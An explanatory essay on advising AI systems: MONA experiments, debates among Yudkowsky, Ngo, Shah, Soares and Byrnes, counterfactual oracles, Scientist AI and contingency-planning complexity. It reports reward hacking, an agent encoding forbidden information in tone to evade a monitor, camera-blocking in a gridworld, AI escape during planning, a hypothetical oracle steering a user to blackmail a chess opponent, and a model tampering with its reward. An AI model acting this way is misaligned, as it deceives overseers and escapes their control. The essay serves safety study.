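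The researchers set the correct answer to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. The correct answer matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. An agent that relied on finances alone could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that knew the nationality could reach 1. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, which required using nationality, but the monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both agents.

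The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summaries, it described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but stressed that an English teacher with identical figures had very little money left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, which left the correct answer the same, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's barely changed.

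The monitor may have had little to do with the disguise. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspected that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. A fault can therefore end up hidden even when training doesn't penalise its visible form.

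A variation on the loan task tested the rule about outcomes. The researchers gave the summary to a fixed decision-maker and used the result of the loan decision as the approval for the summary. MONA then failed. The agent again hid the nationality in the summary's tone, because doing so led the decision-maker to a better score. The training was still myopic in form, but the approval now depended on the outcome. An advisor whose approval depends on how well people do after following its advice would have the same incentive.

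The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes more steps. The agent moves around a grid, usually four by four, and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point, and each move loses 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn 2 points, minus the deductions for its moves. The score that reflects what the designers wanted subtracts a point for the second box, so the trick earns nothing even before those deductions.

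MONA agents with good approval pushed in one box, while agents that took enough future rewards into account learned to block the camera. The researchers calculated approval from how valuable each position was to an agent that did the task properly, and added random errors to imitate an unreliable judge. With large errors, an agent had to consider more future steps to do the task well, but some intermediate settings still gave good performance without blocking the camera. In another experiment, the researchers began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to stop.

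These results are good evidence about what training rewards, but much weaker evidence about human judges, because models and formulas supplied all the approval. The researchers also designed the tasks to make hacks possible, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. For the programming task, they had to tell the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good to improve, and they thought this subtly affected what it learned. Another task, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers had expected ordinary training to teach the agents to share out the wins at very low prices, but the agents only experimented with this before returning to normal bidding.

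No agent in the study advised anyone. The argument applies to advice only if a hack can continue from one step to the next through a person's actions, as it can through a program's. That seems likely when the person does what the advisor says, but the hack would be less reliable if the person made mistakes or refused steps.

### Strategies that the judge cannot follow

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder. The move, now known as "Move 37", turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for MONA to produce such a move, because a judge who did not see its value would have rated it low. People would also give a low rating to the first step of any strategy they do not understand. Even the control run in the DNA experiment would get a low rating from someone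 who saw only that it copied DNA nobody needed.

How much performance this loses depends on the judge. Filan (2025) discussed with David Lindner, one of the researchers, whether the method could produce AI smarter than people. The paper proves that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the true value of the situation an action leads to, assuming perfect play from then on. A second theorem shows that if the approval equals the value under a human expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. So the advisor can improve on the people who judge it, one step at a time. But both theorems assume that the approval is exact, and real judges make mistakes even about their own prospects.

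A common reply to the objection about cost is that judges do not have to be able to do the task themselves. In the strictest form of approval, judges rate an action by how much it would help them finish the job. In a looser form, they rate how useful the action looks if the agent will carry on, so they can approve a good step towards something that only the agent could complete. The experiments used the looser form.

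The advisor can also explain its advice. If it tells the judge what the control run will rule out, the judge has a reason to rate that step highly. But training will then reward whatever explanation wins approval. Byrnes expected explanations to become more elaborate and then manipulative, and even false where auditors could not check them. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that explanations make single-step hacks more likely.

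The developers can instead find a better judge. Ratings used for training can take much longer than decisions in daily use, so the developers could commission a research project or open a prediction market, where people bet on how useful a step will prove. AI assistants could check calculations and look for side effects. A stronger judge can approve more strategies, but the developers then have to trust that judge. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high score, and training on their forecast would reward the hack.

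The judge could also be another AI system. A weaker system that people trust would make the decisions, with advice from a stronger system that they do not trust. The developers would reward the stronger system for advice that the weaker one rates as convincing, whatever happens afterwards. The stronger system would then get no reward for a hidden plan. It would still be rewarded for being persuasive, so the weaker system would have to be hard to fool.

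Developers can also relax the method by letting the rewards of a few later steps count. The number of steps that count is the *optimisation horizon*, while the plan horizon is the number of steps the advisor gives at once. An advisor trained with an optimisation horizon of forty steps can still give one instruction at a time. A longer optimisation horizon usually makes the system more capable but also gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks. In a version of the camera task with four partly transparent boxes, agents could safely have a longer optimisation horizon when blocking the camera took three boxes than when it took one. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many steps the easiest hack requires.

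Whether MONA is worth its drawbacks depends on how often people would miss a hack. If they can see the hack, they can correct the reward, train the system again, and keep the benefit of strategies they had not thought of. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA, except where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable. Training against a weak monitor, they argued, is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the faults that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect. In a companion essay, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah present the method as a way to prevent some bad behaviour that people know to expect but could not recognise.

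Even then, the method only removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks. A system might still acquire long-term aims while it learns to predict its judges, as Byrnes feared, or take the first step of a hack because it happened to look good. The judge's rating has to account for everything that can go wrong within a step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than people can evaluate accurately.

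However, the formula does not require small steps. Developers could treat a whole payroll plan as a single action, ask people to rate it before anyone carried it out, and ignore how the transfer went. The advisor would then have no incentive to produce results the judges had not foreseen. But the judges would have to spot the third and nineteenth instructions among the forty, and any trick they missed would count as a single-step hack.

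## The case that the form of the advice matters little

Supporters of complete plans rely on readers to find the danger before anyone acts, while supporters of single steps rely on training that gives the advisor no reason to create it. A third view is that the danger comes from an advisor that pursues the wrong aim when it searches for plans, and that it matters little whether the advisor gives the result all at once or one step at a time.

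Suppose a hospital asks an advisor how to shorten its waiting list for operations, and the advisor scores each plan by the number of names on the list a year later. Hiring two surgeons scores well, but making family doctors fill in long paperwork before they can refer anyone scores better, because fewer patients reach the list. The paperwork scores higher whether the advisor introduces it directly, gives the manager a complete plan, or suggests it as a single step and checks on progress a few days later. A manager would probably notice the problem with this plan, but a much stronger search might find a plan whose faults nobody notices.

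Proponents of the third view also argue that an advisor that only answers questions can still end up running a hospital, if the manager reports every result to it and then does whatever it says next.

### Danger in the search

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), an online discussion, Ngo asked about an AI that makes far better plans than people can but only writes them down. Yudkowsky asked how the AI selects the plans, and why it should matter that its output passes through people. If an AI designed molecular machines, a laboratory would make the same molecules whether the AI sent it the DNA sequences directly or a person retyped them from a screen into an email.

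The process he had in mind is the search in Karnofsky's planning program, which predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one with the best score. To explain the danger without invoking a mind, Yudkowsky imagined a faulty time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no desires, but if killing its operators leads to more paperclips, its outputs may kill them. He compared a planner that does not steer towards outcomes to "nonwet water", since a plan is a path to an outcome.

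Ngo proposed a planner that people would give a hypothetical situation and a goal, and that would work out how to achieve the goal in that situation. He argued that it would reason about consequences without choosing its own words to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would produce one. He also pointed out that people could describe the real world as the hypothetical situation, and the same planner, unchanged, would then be planning for the real world.

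That last point is right about the plan but leaves out how the planner treats its readers. There are two ways to score a plan p for the hospital:

- the length of the waiting list if the staff carry out p;
- the length of the waiting list if the manager sees p.

A planner that uses the first score gains nothing by disguising the long form as a safety measure, because that score is calculated as if the staff will carry out the plan. Under the second score, the disguise helps because it makes the manager more likely to agree. *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* describes a similar separation, in which a tool chooses its answer independently of how it presents it.

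The separation may not last. People will correct a planner that produces manipulative plans, and their corrections will favour plans they do not recognise as manipulative, so a planner that began with the first score could gradually learn something closer to the second. Even if the separation does last, it only removes the reason to deceive the manager; the long form still does best on the first score, and patients still go untreated.

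Ngo also asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, since 1% of a search through a billion possibilities is still ten million. For the system to be safe, he argued, that share would have to be too small for it to work out a method. He also doubted that an AI would divide its thinking by the distinctions people care about, because a clever piece of chemistry and a clever lie would both be outputs that lead to the goal.

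When Ngo suggested limiting the system to a short, high-level plan, Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. The program is safe because it has done no work to find a plan. In his view, a plan's danger comes from how hard it was to find.

Yudkowsky argued that strong planning involves steering towards outcomes, but he gave less support for the premise that an AI able to solve very hard problems in one field will also be able to plan against people. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and can therefore drive blue ones, and he noted that people design cars without having evolved a part of the brain for it. But he also said he had not found a way to teach others what he saw in such cases, and he allowed that a narrow AI that designs molecular machines was possible, though he didn't expect one. The car-driving analogy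 assumes that designing molecules and manipulating people have as much in common as driving red and blue cars, which is the point in dispute.

In Shah and Yudkowsky (2021), Shah questioned Yudkowsky's related claim that effective planning by its nature conflicts with *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Shah asked whether this meant that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence could not write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. He found that hard to believe, but could not see how Yudkowsky's position avoided that conclusion.

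### Too weak to matter or too strong to be safe

Shah had summarised Yudkowsky's view as being that a system that only states plans might be a small improvement. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky rejected even that. If the plans are meant to be powerful enough for people to save the world with them, he replied, leaving the execution to people is no significant improvement. If the plans are too weak to have large effects, the AI is strategically no different from a rock, which he had already used with Ngo as an example of something very safe that can't save the world.

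The dilemma depends on what the advice is for. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence for the first three months to two years. After that, so many would have it that somebody would destroy the world. In his view, one of the early groups would therefore need to use its system for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to prevent this. An advisor that shortens hospital waiting lists is useless for that task. But a hospital can still benefit from it, and the form of the advice can affect how many of the advisor's ordinary mistakes people catch.

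For the strongest advisors, the dilemma directly answers Shah's argument that an AI would need more ability to cause a disaster if humans carried out its plans, because Yudkowsky thought that no sufficiently useful work lay below that higher threshold. He suspected that optimists avoided this conclusion by staying vague about what the AI would do. They imagine an AI that "just helps people" giving out complete recipes for molecular factories when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe.

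Shah responded with examples of tasks that might be both useful and safe. An AI could examine a neural network and label its parts in words or pictures that people understand. It could rewrite the network as readable computer code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could use for tests or further training. Yudkowsky thought these tools would give people better evidence that their AI systems were planning to kill them but no way to stop it. He did not say that the tools themselves would be dangerous.

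Shah thought the tools would significantly reduce the risk, and that he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how hard it is to make an AI pursue what people want. If that is easier than Yudkowsky believed, modest help from an advisor may be enough, and the dilemma would be less serious. Developers could test part of this by planting known faults in a set of networks, giving researchers the tools, and measuring how many faults they can both find and repair. A good result would not show that the same repairs work on a system far more capable than its makers.

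### Counting the plans that would work

Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) is a partly fictional account of a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks Arnold to picture a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, before anyone has chosen or carried one out. Most of the plans would fail. Most of those that might succeed involve acquiring resources, since money, equipment and influence help with almost any difficult goal. And most ways of acquiring resources harm people, because a full description of what people value is long and complicated, and a plan can succeed without fitting it.

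A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could defeat human review. Suppose an acceptable plan must satisfy 20 conditions, and each plan that would cure cancer has an independent one-in-two chance of satisfying each condition. Then only about one effective plan in a million (2²⁰) is acceptable. Someone who asks for 100 effective plans has roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of receiving an acceptable one. Reviewers who wrongly approve one bad plan in a thousand will approve about a thousand bad plans for every good one.

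The calculation assumes the advisor picks at random among plans that would work, but developers would not build one that way. A system trained on human writing is more likely to propose hospital trials than robbery, because people who write about curing cancer propose trials. Arnold considers training an oracle to give only plans that seem reasonable, but says it isn't obvious whether this would help, because the plans might be deceptive. Wentworth's argument shows that people need a search aimed at acceptable plans, but not how often a trained advisor would lack one.

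Ngo's reply, in the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, was to substitute other tasks for curing cancer:

- beating a chess grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics
- founding a billion-dollar company
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
- solving the problem of AI alignment
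- taking over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure each time. Ngo wrote that it clearly fails for chess, very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the mathematics. He was willing to accept it for the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should be grouped with the galaxy rather than with the other three.

One commenter answered that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while running a company involves dealing with customers, rivals and the law. Another commenter thought that an algorithm might make a billion dollars safely by trading shares, but that building a product in a competitive industry would teach an AI to outwit people. Ngo agreed that difficulty and contact with the world matter, but asked why danger should begin at that level and not at half or ten times it.

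Another commenter pointed out that a very capable agent might misbehave even when its task was chess, for example by acquiring resources or disabling its opponents. Ngo accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because if a highly capable agent would misbehave on almost any task, its misbehaviour is little evidence about which tasks require such an agent. He cared whether the first AI able to do each task would be better at that task than at taking over the world. Evolution shaped people for building civilisations more than for mathematics, and they dominated the planet without first proving the Riemann hypothesis, but developers might train machines that are better at mathematics than at gaining power.

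Yudkowsky himself distinguished between kinds of work. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. A computer can check such a proof, and the proof need not mention anything outside mathematics. Science is different because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and people have to understand its results. The AI may also have to design experiments, which is planning because it means searching for actions with particular consequences. The order in which AI systems master the tasks on Ngo's list, and how they behave while doing them, would be evidence about where to draw the line between these kinds of work.

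### The trap and the escape

Steven Byrnes distinguished two accidents that could happen when people ask an AI to design tiny robots. In the first, a trap, the AI hands over something that looks like the design but does something else when built. People can avoid the trap if they are confident that the AI was really trying to produce the design, but reaching that confidence would mean solving the alignment problem. They can also avoid it if they understand the design well enough to check it, even though they could not have invented it, but Byrnes thought it would be dangerous to count on that.

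The second accident, an escape, happens while the AI is still working. It seems to be designing robots but is breaking out of the computer system that contains it. Byrnes explains that a difficult design requires new ideas, so the AI has to decide what to read, which possibilities to pursue and when to learn something else, such as the chemistry of boron. To write the plan that people asked for, it therefore has to make and carry out plans of its own. Reading an article about boron is harmless, but seizing more computers would also help the AI understand boron, and Byrnes knew of no way to make a powerful AI that would always stop at reading.

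People can review a complete plan only after the planning has finished, so the review can't prevent an escape during the planning. Asking for one step at a time doesn't help either if the advisor does the same amount of planning before it gives the first step. An advisor that plans only one step ahead may have less need for extra resources, but people can't tell from its advice how far ahead it has planned.

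Byrnes argued that hard planning requires an agent-like process. He also argued that no method he knew of could confine such a process to harmless actions. Developers can look for evidence on this by recording whether an AI tries to get computing power, files or permissions that its task doesn't require. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio notes that one leading developer had already seen a model try, and fail, to tamper with its own reward. This is some evidence that AI systems can act outside their task before anyone approves a plan, but it doesn't show how common this is in systems that only write advice.

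A plan can also do exactly what people asked and still end badly because the request left something out. An AI might give people a working design for a cheap fusion generator that also makes it easy to build a bomb, because nobody asked about that risk. Careful readers of the complete design might notice the problem, but builders who receive one component at a time would have less chance to.

### An agent with human hands

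The argument about the loop starts by noting that an AI's advice can lead to the same result as its actions. Let hₜ be everything the AI has learned by step t, and let π be its policy. An agent performs the action π(hₜ), while a step-by-step advisor recommends it to the manager. The hospital's future is the same in both cases if the manager follows each recommendation and reports every result accurately. A contingency plan is π written out in advance, so following it exactly also leads to that future if the plan has a branch for everything that happens.

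If people always obey, never make mistakes and take no longer than the agent would, the form of the advice makes no difference. It may matter when they refuse, make mistakes or take longer. The equivalence also assumes that the policy π is the same whichever form the advice takes, but developers who train an advisor on human judgements of each step, as in MONA, may produce a different policy from those who train it on results.

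An advisor asked only for a plan may give one that requires the user to keep coming back for advice. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an oracle how to beat a chess grandmaster. A complete plan would be far too large to use, so the oracle tells the user to open with a pawn, look at the board and then ask for another plan. The user ends up consulting the oracle throughout the game.

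In the same example, the oracle looks for the plan most likely to work and allows for the user becoming ill or overconfident. It therefore tells the user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid and then come back for another plan. The user sees only a polite question, but the grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair and loses as gracefully as he can. Ngo replied that an AI able to plan like this would win more reliably, but that an AI can play very well without this ability. Training for good chess may therefore never produce such an AI.

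### Answers that do not depend on the reader

A common reply is that an oracle differs from an agent even when people act on its answers. An agent chooses its outputs to bring about an outcome, so what it tells people depends on how they will respond, whereas an oracle gives the true answer however they will respond. One participant in the discussion of Bengio argued on these grounds that an oracle does not acquire the worrying property of an agent when people act on its answers.

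The same participant set aside self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and 20 of them will withdraw their savings this week if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle publicly forecasts 20 withdrawals, there will be 20, but if it forecasts 900, customers will panic and 900 will withdraw. Both forecasts are accurate, so training an oracle only for accuracy does not favor the forecast that avoids the panic.

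The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the *counterfactual oracle* to deal with this. After the oracle has answered, a random draw sometimes triggers an event E, in which a machine erases the answer before anyone reads it. The developers wait to see what happens and score the oracle only in those cases. If o is the answer and v the true outcome, the oracle's expected score is

P(E) × E[accuracy(o, v) | E].

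The expectation covers only cases where nobody has read the answer, so the effect of reading it does not affect the score. In the bank example, the best answer is 20. The method works only if the oracle cannot influence the draw and the developers can eventually learn the true outcome.

The laboratory team from the earlier example could ask such an oracle which part the team will have found to be faulty after a month without help. If the draw triggers E, the team works for a month and the developers then score the prediction. Otherwise, the team reads the answer, "primers", and saves a month of work. The hospital could similarly ask what plan a panel of experts will have written by June if nobody reads the oracle's answer. This saves time, and the oracle has no incentive to write something that manipulates the manager, but the plan will be only about as good as the experts' own.

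The method can also fail when there is more than one oracle, because people who read one oracle's answer may change the outcome that the developers use to score another. Bengio proposes a related safeguard, and one critic thought that such a scheme would basically break down if AI systems colluded.

### Scientist AI and the question of what to do

Bengio and his colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training rewards the system for explaining the data, not for pleasing people or changing the world. They would also have it answer some questions as if it did not exist or could not affect anything, much as Armstrong's oracle answers for a world in which nobody reads its answers. They expect more computing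 power to bring the system's answers closer to the single best solution to its training problem.

They also claim that it could design experiments without being an agent. In the failed DNA reaction, for example, if the enzyme, machine, sample and primers are equally likely to be at fault, the team has 2 bits of uncertainty, which two perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would remove. The control run splits the four suspects into two pairs, so it should remove 1 bit. Replacing only the enzyme separates one suspect from the other three and should remove about 0.81 bits. The system needs only to predict the possible results, and a fixed formula then picks the control run. This is still a search over actions, as Yudkowsky said of experimental design, but it scores them by how much the team will learn, not by their effects on the world.

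The difference largely disappears when people ask what they should do to reach a goal. Let G be the goal of a shorter waiting list. The hospital could ask for the probability of G after each action a, and take the action with the highest:

a* = arg max P(G | h, a),

where h is everything that has happened so far. The system might truthfully give 0.6 for hiring surgeons, 0.5 for evening clinics and 0.95 for the long form. Every forecast is honest, and the hospital still introduces the form. The hospital has supplied the goal and made the choice, so the system needs no hidden aim for this to go wrong.

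Bengio acknowledges that people could turn the system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what they observe after each action, which is how step-by-step advice works. The proposal relies on technical safeguards, security and law to prevent people from doing this.

Readers of the proposal disagreed about how much a system's use can change what it is. One argued that anyone who acts on the system's advice in any way has made it an agent. Another replied that training matters more than use, and that nobody would train this system on the outcomes of the experiments it suggested. A third compared the problem to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding it. This reader suggested that a model and its use might together form an agent even when neither is one alone.

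The participant who had defended oracles still thought that a feedback loop could, in principle, easily produce dangerous agency, but found an oracle that merely printed a plan much less worrying. Another thought the printed plan was plausibly, but not certainly, less worrying, and pointed out that people often use an oracle's answers in obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. If the participants are right about loops, the form of the advice does matter, because step-by-step advice depends on the loop and a complete plan breaks it.

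Critics also doubted that Scientist AI could be as free of agency as the proposal suggests. An AI that ranks chess moves becomes a player once someone plays its top-rated move for it. Several theories may also fit the data equally well, and a very intelligent system could choose between them in ways that nobody could monitor. A defender of the general approach described a spectrum of training rather than a sharp boundary. At one end, developers train a system on a company's share price over years of rapid decisions. At the other, they judge each output by itself and ignore its effects. Systems trained on isolated outputs seem less likely to become powerful agents. But if agency makes a system better at difficult work, these systems may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and nobody in the discussion could say how much agency the extra power would restore.

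Researchers could test part of this dispute by experiment. They could ask an advisor for the probability that each plan will shorten the waiting list if the staff carry it out exactly. In some trials they would tell the advisor that the manager will follow its top-rated plan, and in others that the manager will do the opposite. The correct probabilities are the same in both cases, so an advisor that reverses its ranking is probably trying to steer the manager. However, an advisor that detected the test could keep its ranking steady and steer only in real use. To measure the effect of form directly, researchers could give some teams a harmful contingency plan all at once and others the same plan one step at a time, then compare how many teams stopped before the harmful step.

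## How long a plan must be to cover what might happen

The laboratory team's document contains seven instructions, but the team carries out only three. The gap between the number of instructions an advisor must write and the number people will carry out grows very quickly as plans get longer. This is the main practical objection to complete plans.

Let b be the number of results that may follow each action, and d the number of actions the executor will carry out. A plan for every case needs one first action, b second actions (one for each result of the first), b² third actions, and so on. The number of written actions is

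N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (bᵈ − 1) / (b − 1).

Multiplying the series by b shifts every term one place, so bN − N = bᵈ − 1. Dividing by b − 1 gives the short form. In the laboratory, b = 2 and d = 3, so N = 7.

If each action has three possible results and the executor takes ten actions, the plan contains (59,049 − 1) / 2 = 29,524 written actions, of which the executor carries out ten. At one minute per action, the whole plan takes about 492 hours to read, or twelve weeks of full-time work. An executor who is given one action at a time reads only ten actions, which takes ten minutes. Two-thirds of the long plan consists of alternative versions of the tenth action, and the executor will need only one of them.

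| Results per action | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| 3 | 121 | 29,524 | about 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 781 | 2,441,406 | about 24 trillion |

These figures assume that every action has several possible results and that each result calls for a different continuation. Most practical plans branch less. If only three of the ten actions have uncertain results, with three possibilities each, the plan's length depends on when those actions come. The plan has 202 written actions if they are the first three, but only 46 if they are the seventh, eighth and ninth. An advisor could therefore shorten a plan by putting the uncertain actions late, though people usually want to learn early whether a plan will work.

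### A reasoner as a compressed plan

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued in a 2022 comment on Arnold's account of talking with Wentworth that nobody could write the tree for hard enough goals. In his example, a planner who wants to write down in advance what a biologist would do must list the possible results of her first experiment, choose a second experiment for each result, and so on.

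When an experiment surprises the biologist, she has to think about the result and may have to change the concepts she uses. Even with unlimited paper, a planner would have to do that thinking beforehand for every result that might occur, whereas the biologist does it only for the results she gets. Soares described a reasoner as a compressed plan because a short instruction to do some research and think about the results can replace the whole tree.

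He concluded that an oracle asked for a plan of this difficulty could return only four things:

- a report that it has found no plan;
- a report that it has run out of memory or time;
- a plan that involves running a reasoner while the work is under way;
- a request for observations as they come in, with one local action in return each time, which people by default will not understand.

An oracle that finds no plan or runs out of resources is practically useless. If the plan runs a reasoner, people have to make sure the reasoner is safe, and they can't do that by reading the plan's other instructions. If the oracle asks for observations, it is itself the reasoner, and Soares thought that calling it an oracle gave people false comfort.

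He also doubted that the oracle could solve the problem by designing a safe reasoner for its plan. He thought an AI that understood how to build a mind with clear parts and known aims would probably arrive later than AIs that could do great damage. The first good enough reasoner would more likely come from a system that had learned in many practice environments, and its goals might be impossible to separate from the rest of it. One commenter imagined an AI that could find a clean design but was still too weak to help anyone gain much power. The commenter then became less confident, partly because it was unclear why safety researchers would get this ability out of the AI when other researchers had not.

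Soares conceded that curing cancer does not obviously require a plan with a reasoner in it, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy. He later agreed that people can compress some plans without going as far as a full reasoner, and said he had oversimplified. He still thought that asking an AI only for plans leaves open the main questions of how the AI compressed the plan, what kind of thinking the plan starts, and why that thinking should lead to good results.

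Soares's list leaves out an ordinary case, in which the person carrying out the plan does the reasoning. The advisor can tell a biologist to run an experiment and use her judgement about the next one. This plan still depends on a reasoner, but she is a human, and people have long experience of working with one another. However, the plan can achieve only what she can work out herself, so it does not help with the goals Soares had in mind.

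Supporters of single steps can also dispute that the actions would be impossible to understand, since MONA favours actions whose use the judges can see. The drawback is that this means giving up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose use the judges might not see.

### A chess book for a beginner

Soares used chess as an example of a small, well-defined problem that is already too large for a full plan, so a chess program has to run again after each of the opponent's moves. Other commenters asked what a shorter set of instructions could achieve. One commenter said they would not be surprised if a few readable pages gave a weak player a better than even chance of beating a particular expert once, by exploiting habits that nobody had noticed. A casual player replied that chess depends on looking ahead and judging positions, and that a person following written rules for doing so might need hours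 for each move.

The discussion came to focus on whether a book could help a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. The book might contain a line of moves that leaves Carlsen few sensible replies. If he makes the expected reply with probability p each time, he follows a line with d replies to the end with probability pᵈ. For a 40-move line in which each reply is 98% predictable, that probability is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

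Actual replies are much less predictable. A commenter searched a database of games for a forcing opening and found a six-move line in the Nimzo-Indian Defence. The expected replies had frequencies of 73%, 72%, 83%, 100%, 55% and 85%, the first two from Carlsen's own games and the others from all players. Multiplying these gives about a 20% chance that the opponent makes all six. The position is then still playable for both sides, so the beginner still has to win from there. If later replies were about as predictable, an opponent would follow a 30-move line in roughly one game in 3,000.

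A book can contain more than one line. The commenter thought that even a beginner who could memorise 1,000 moves perfectly would need several forced wins that every strong player and program had missed. Another participant thought games vary less than this assumes, because world champions sometimes play a program's preferred move ten times in a row in games that nobody designed to be forcing. Both agreed the task becomes much harder if Carlsen suspects what is happening. He can then choose an unusual reply, even a slightly bad one, for which the beginner has no instruction.

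The book could instead teach principles, such as capturing towards the centre or not moving the pawns around the king. One commenter was very confident that Carlsen would still easily beat a reader with a perfect book of normal length. The beginner has to notice that a capture is possible before applying a rule about captures, and has to choose between rules that conflict, which takes practice. Chess players often get worse after reading a book until they have absorbed its advice.

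The reply was that people have put great effort into playing chess well but much less into explaining it. Players already rely on concepts such as "pressure", which let them see trouble coming without calculating every line. A perfect book might introduce a hundred more such concepts and explain them so well that readers remembered them at once. The sceptic had objected that even ideal material could not speed up learning very much, but withdrew the objection after another commenter pointed to research on *machine teaching*, in which a teacher selects the examples that help a learner most. Nobody in the discussion had tested such a book on beginners.

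If the optimists are right, a short text can replace a large part of an enormous tree, and no AI has to run during the game. The text would work by making its reader better at chess, so people could not check it the way they check a list of moves. They would have to judge both whether its principles were sound and what a beginner would do with them.

### What planning theory proves

Computer scientists have found that how hard it is to find a plan under uncertainty depends on what the executor can observe. With no observations, the plan must be conformant, meaning a fixed sequence of actions that works from every starting point. With full observation, the executor knows the exact situation after every action. Under partial observability, as in the laboratory, the executor sees only part of the situation and may have to act to find out more.

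*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) completed the set of results on how hard it is to decide whether a plan that is certain to succeed exists. The table shows how the computing resources needed for the hardest cases grow with the length of the problem description, and gives the standard name of each complexity class.

| What the executor can observe | Actions with certain effects | Actions with uncertain effects |
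|---|---|---|
| Everything | Polynomial memory (PSPACE) | Exponential time (EXP) |
| Nothing | Exponential memory (EXPSPACE) | Exponential memory (EXPSPACE) |
| Part of the situation | Exponential memory (EXPSPACE) | Doubly exponential time (2-EXP) |

Planning under partial observability is difficult because the executor may not be able to tell which situation they are in, so the plan has to deal with sets of situations. Ten facts that may each be true or false describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. These can form 2¹⁰²⁴ different sets, a number with 309 digits. In the worst case, a single run of the plan may have to pass through a number of sets that is doubly exponential in the number of facts.

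Rintanen's result is about the hardest problems that fit the description, so it does not show that a typical laboratory problem is hard. It also assumes that the planner can list all the relevant facts in advance. Soares's biologist cannot do this, because the work may require concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

Looking for a plan that works with 90% probability, instead of one that is certain to work, generally makes the planning problem harder. If the plan can be any length and the executor can observe only part of the situation or none of it, no procedure can decide in every case whether such a plan exists, because a longer plan may always raise the chance of success a little further. Limiting how long the executor will keep going makes the question decidable.

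Another approach is to limit the number of branches. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2003) describes NASA's practical reasons for doing so in the daily plans of a Mars rover. Scientists and mission staff must be able to understand and change a plan, and they have limited time to simulate its effects on energy, temperature and movement. The rover also has little storage, and the radio link is slow.

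Their method finds the best plan with at most k points at which the rover looks at its situation and chooses a branch. Let x be the planner's current estimate of the situation, expressed as probabilities, and Vₖ(x) the value of the best plan with k such points left. R(x, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a, and xₐ is the new estimate after it. Leaving out the time remaining and any discount for later rewards,

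Vₖ(x) = max { maxₐ [R(x, a) + Vₖ(xₐ)], Σₒ P(o | x) Vₖ₋₁(xₒ) }.

The planner compares acting without looking, which keeps all k branch points, with looking, which uses one. If the rover looks and observes o, it continues from the improved estimate xₒ. The method must compute the values for zero and one branch points before it can find the best plan with two, so the staff can see how much each extra branch is worth before agreeing to read it.

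A plan with few branches is easier to read but may be harder to find. Bonet (2006), in *Bounded Branching and Modalities in Non-Deterministic Planning*, proved that with full observation, deciding whether a plan with at most k branch points exists needs exponential memory in the worst case. Without the limit, exponential time is enough, and an algorithm that runs in exponential time uses at most exponential memory. A planner without the limit can branch at every step, so it only has to find a good action for each known situation. With the limit, it must find actions between branch points that work in every situation the executor might be in.

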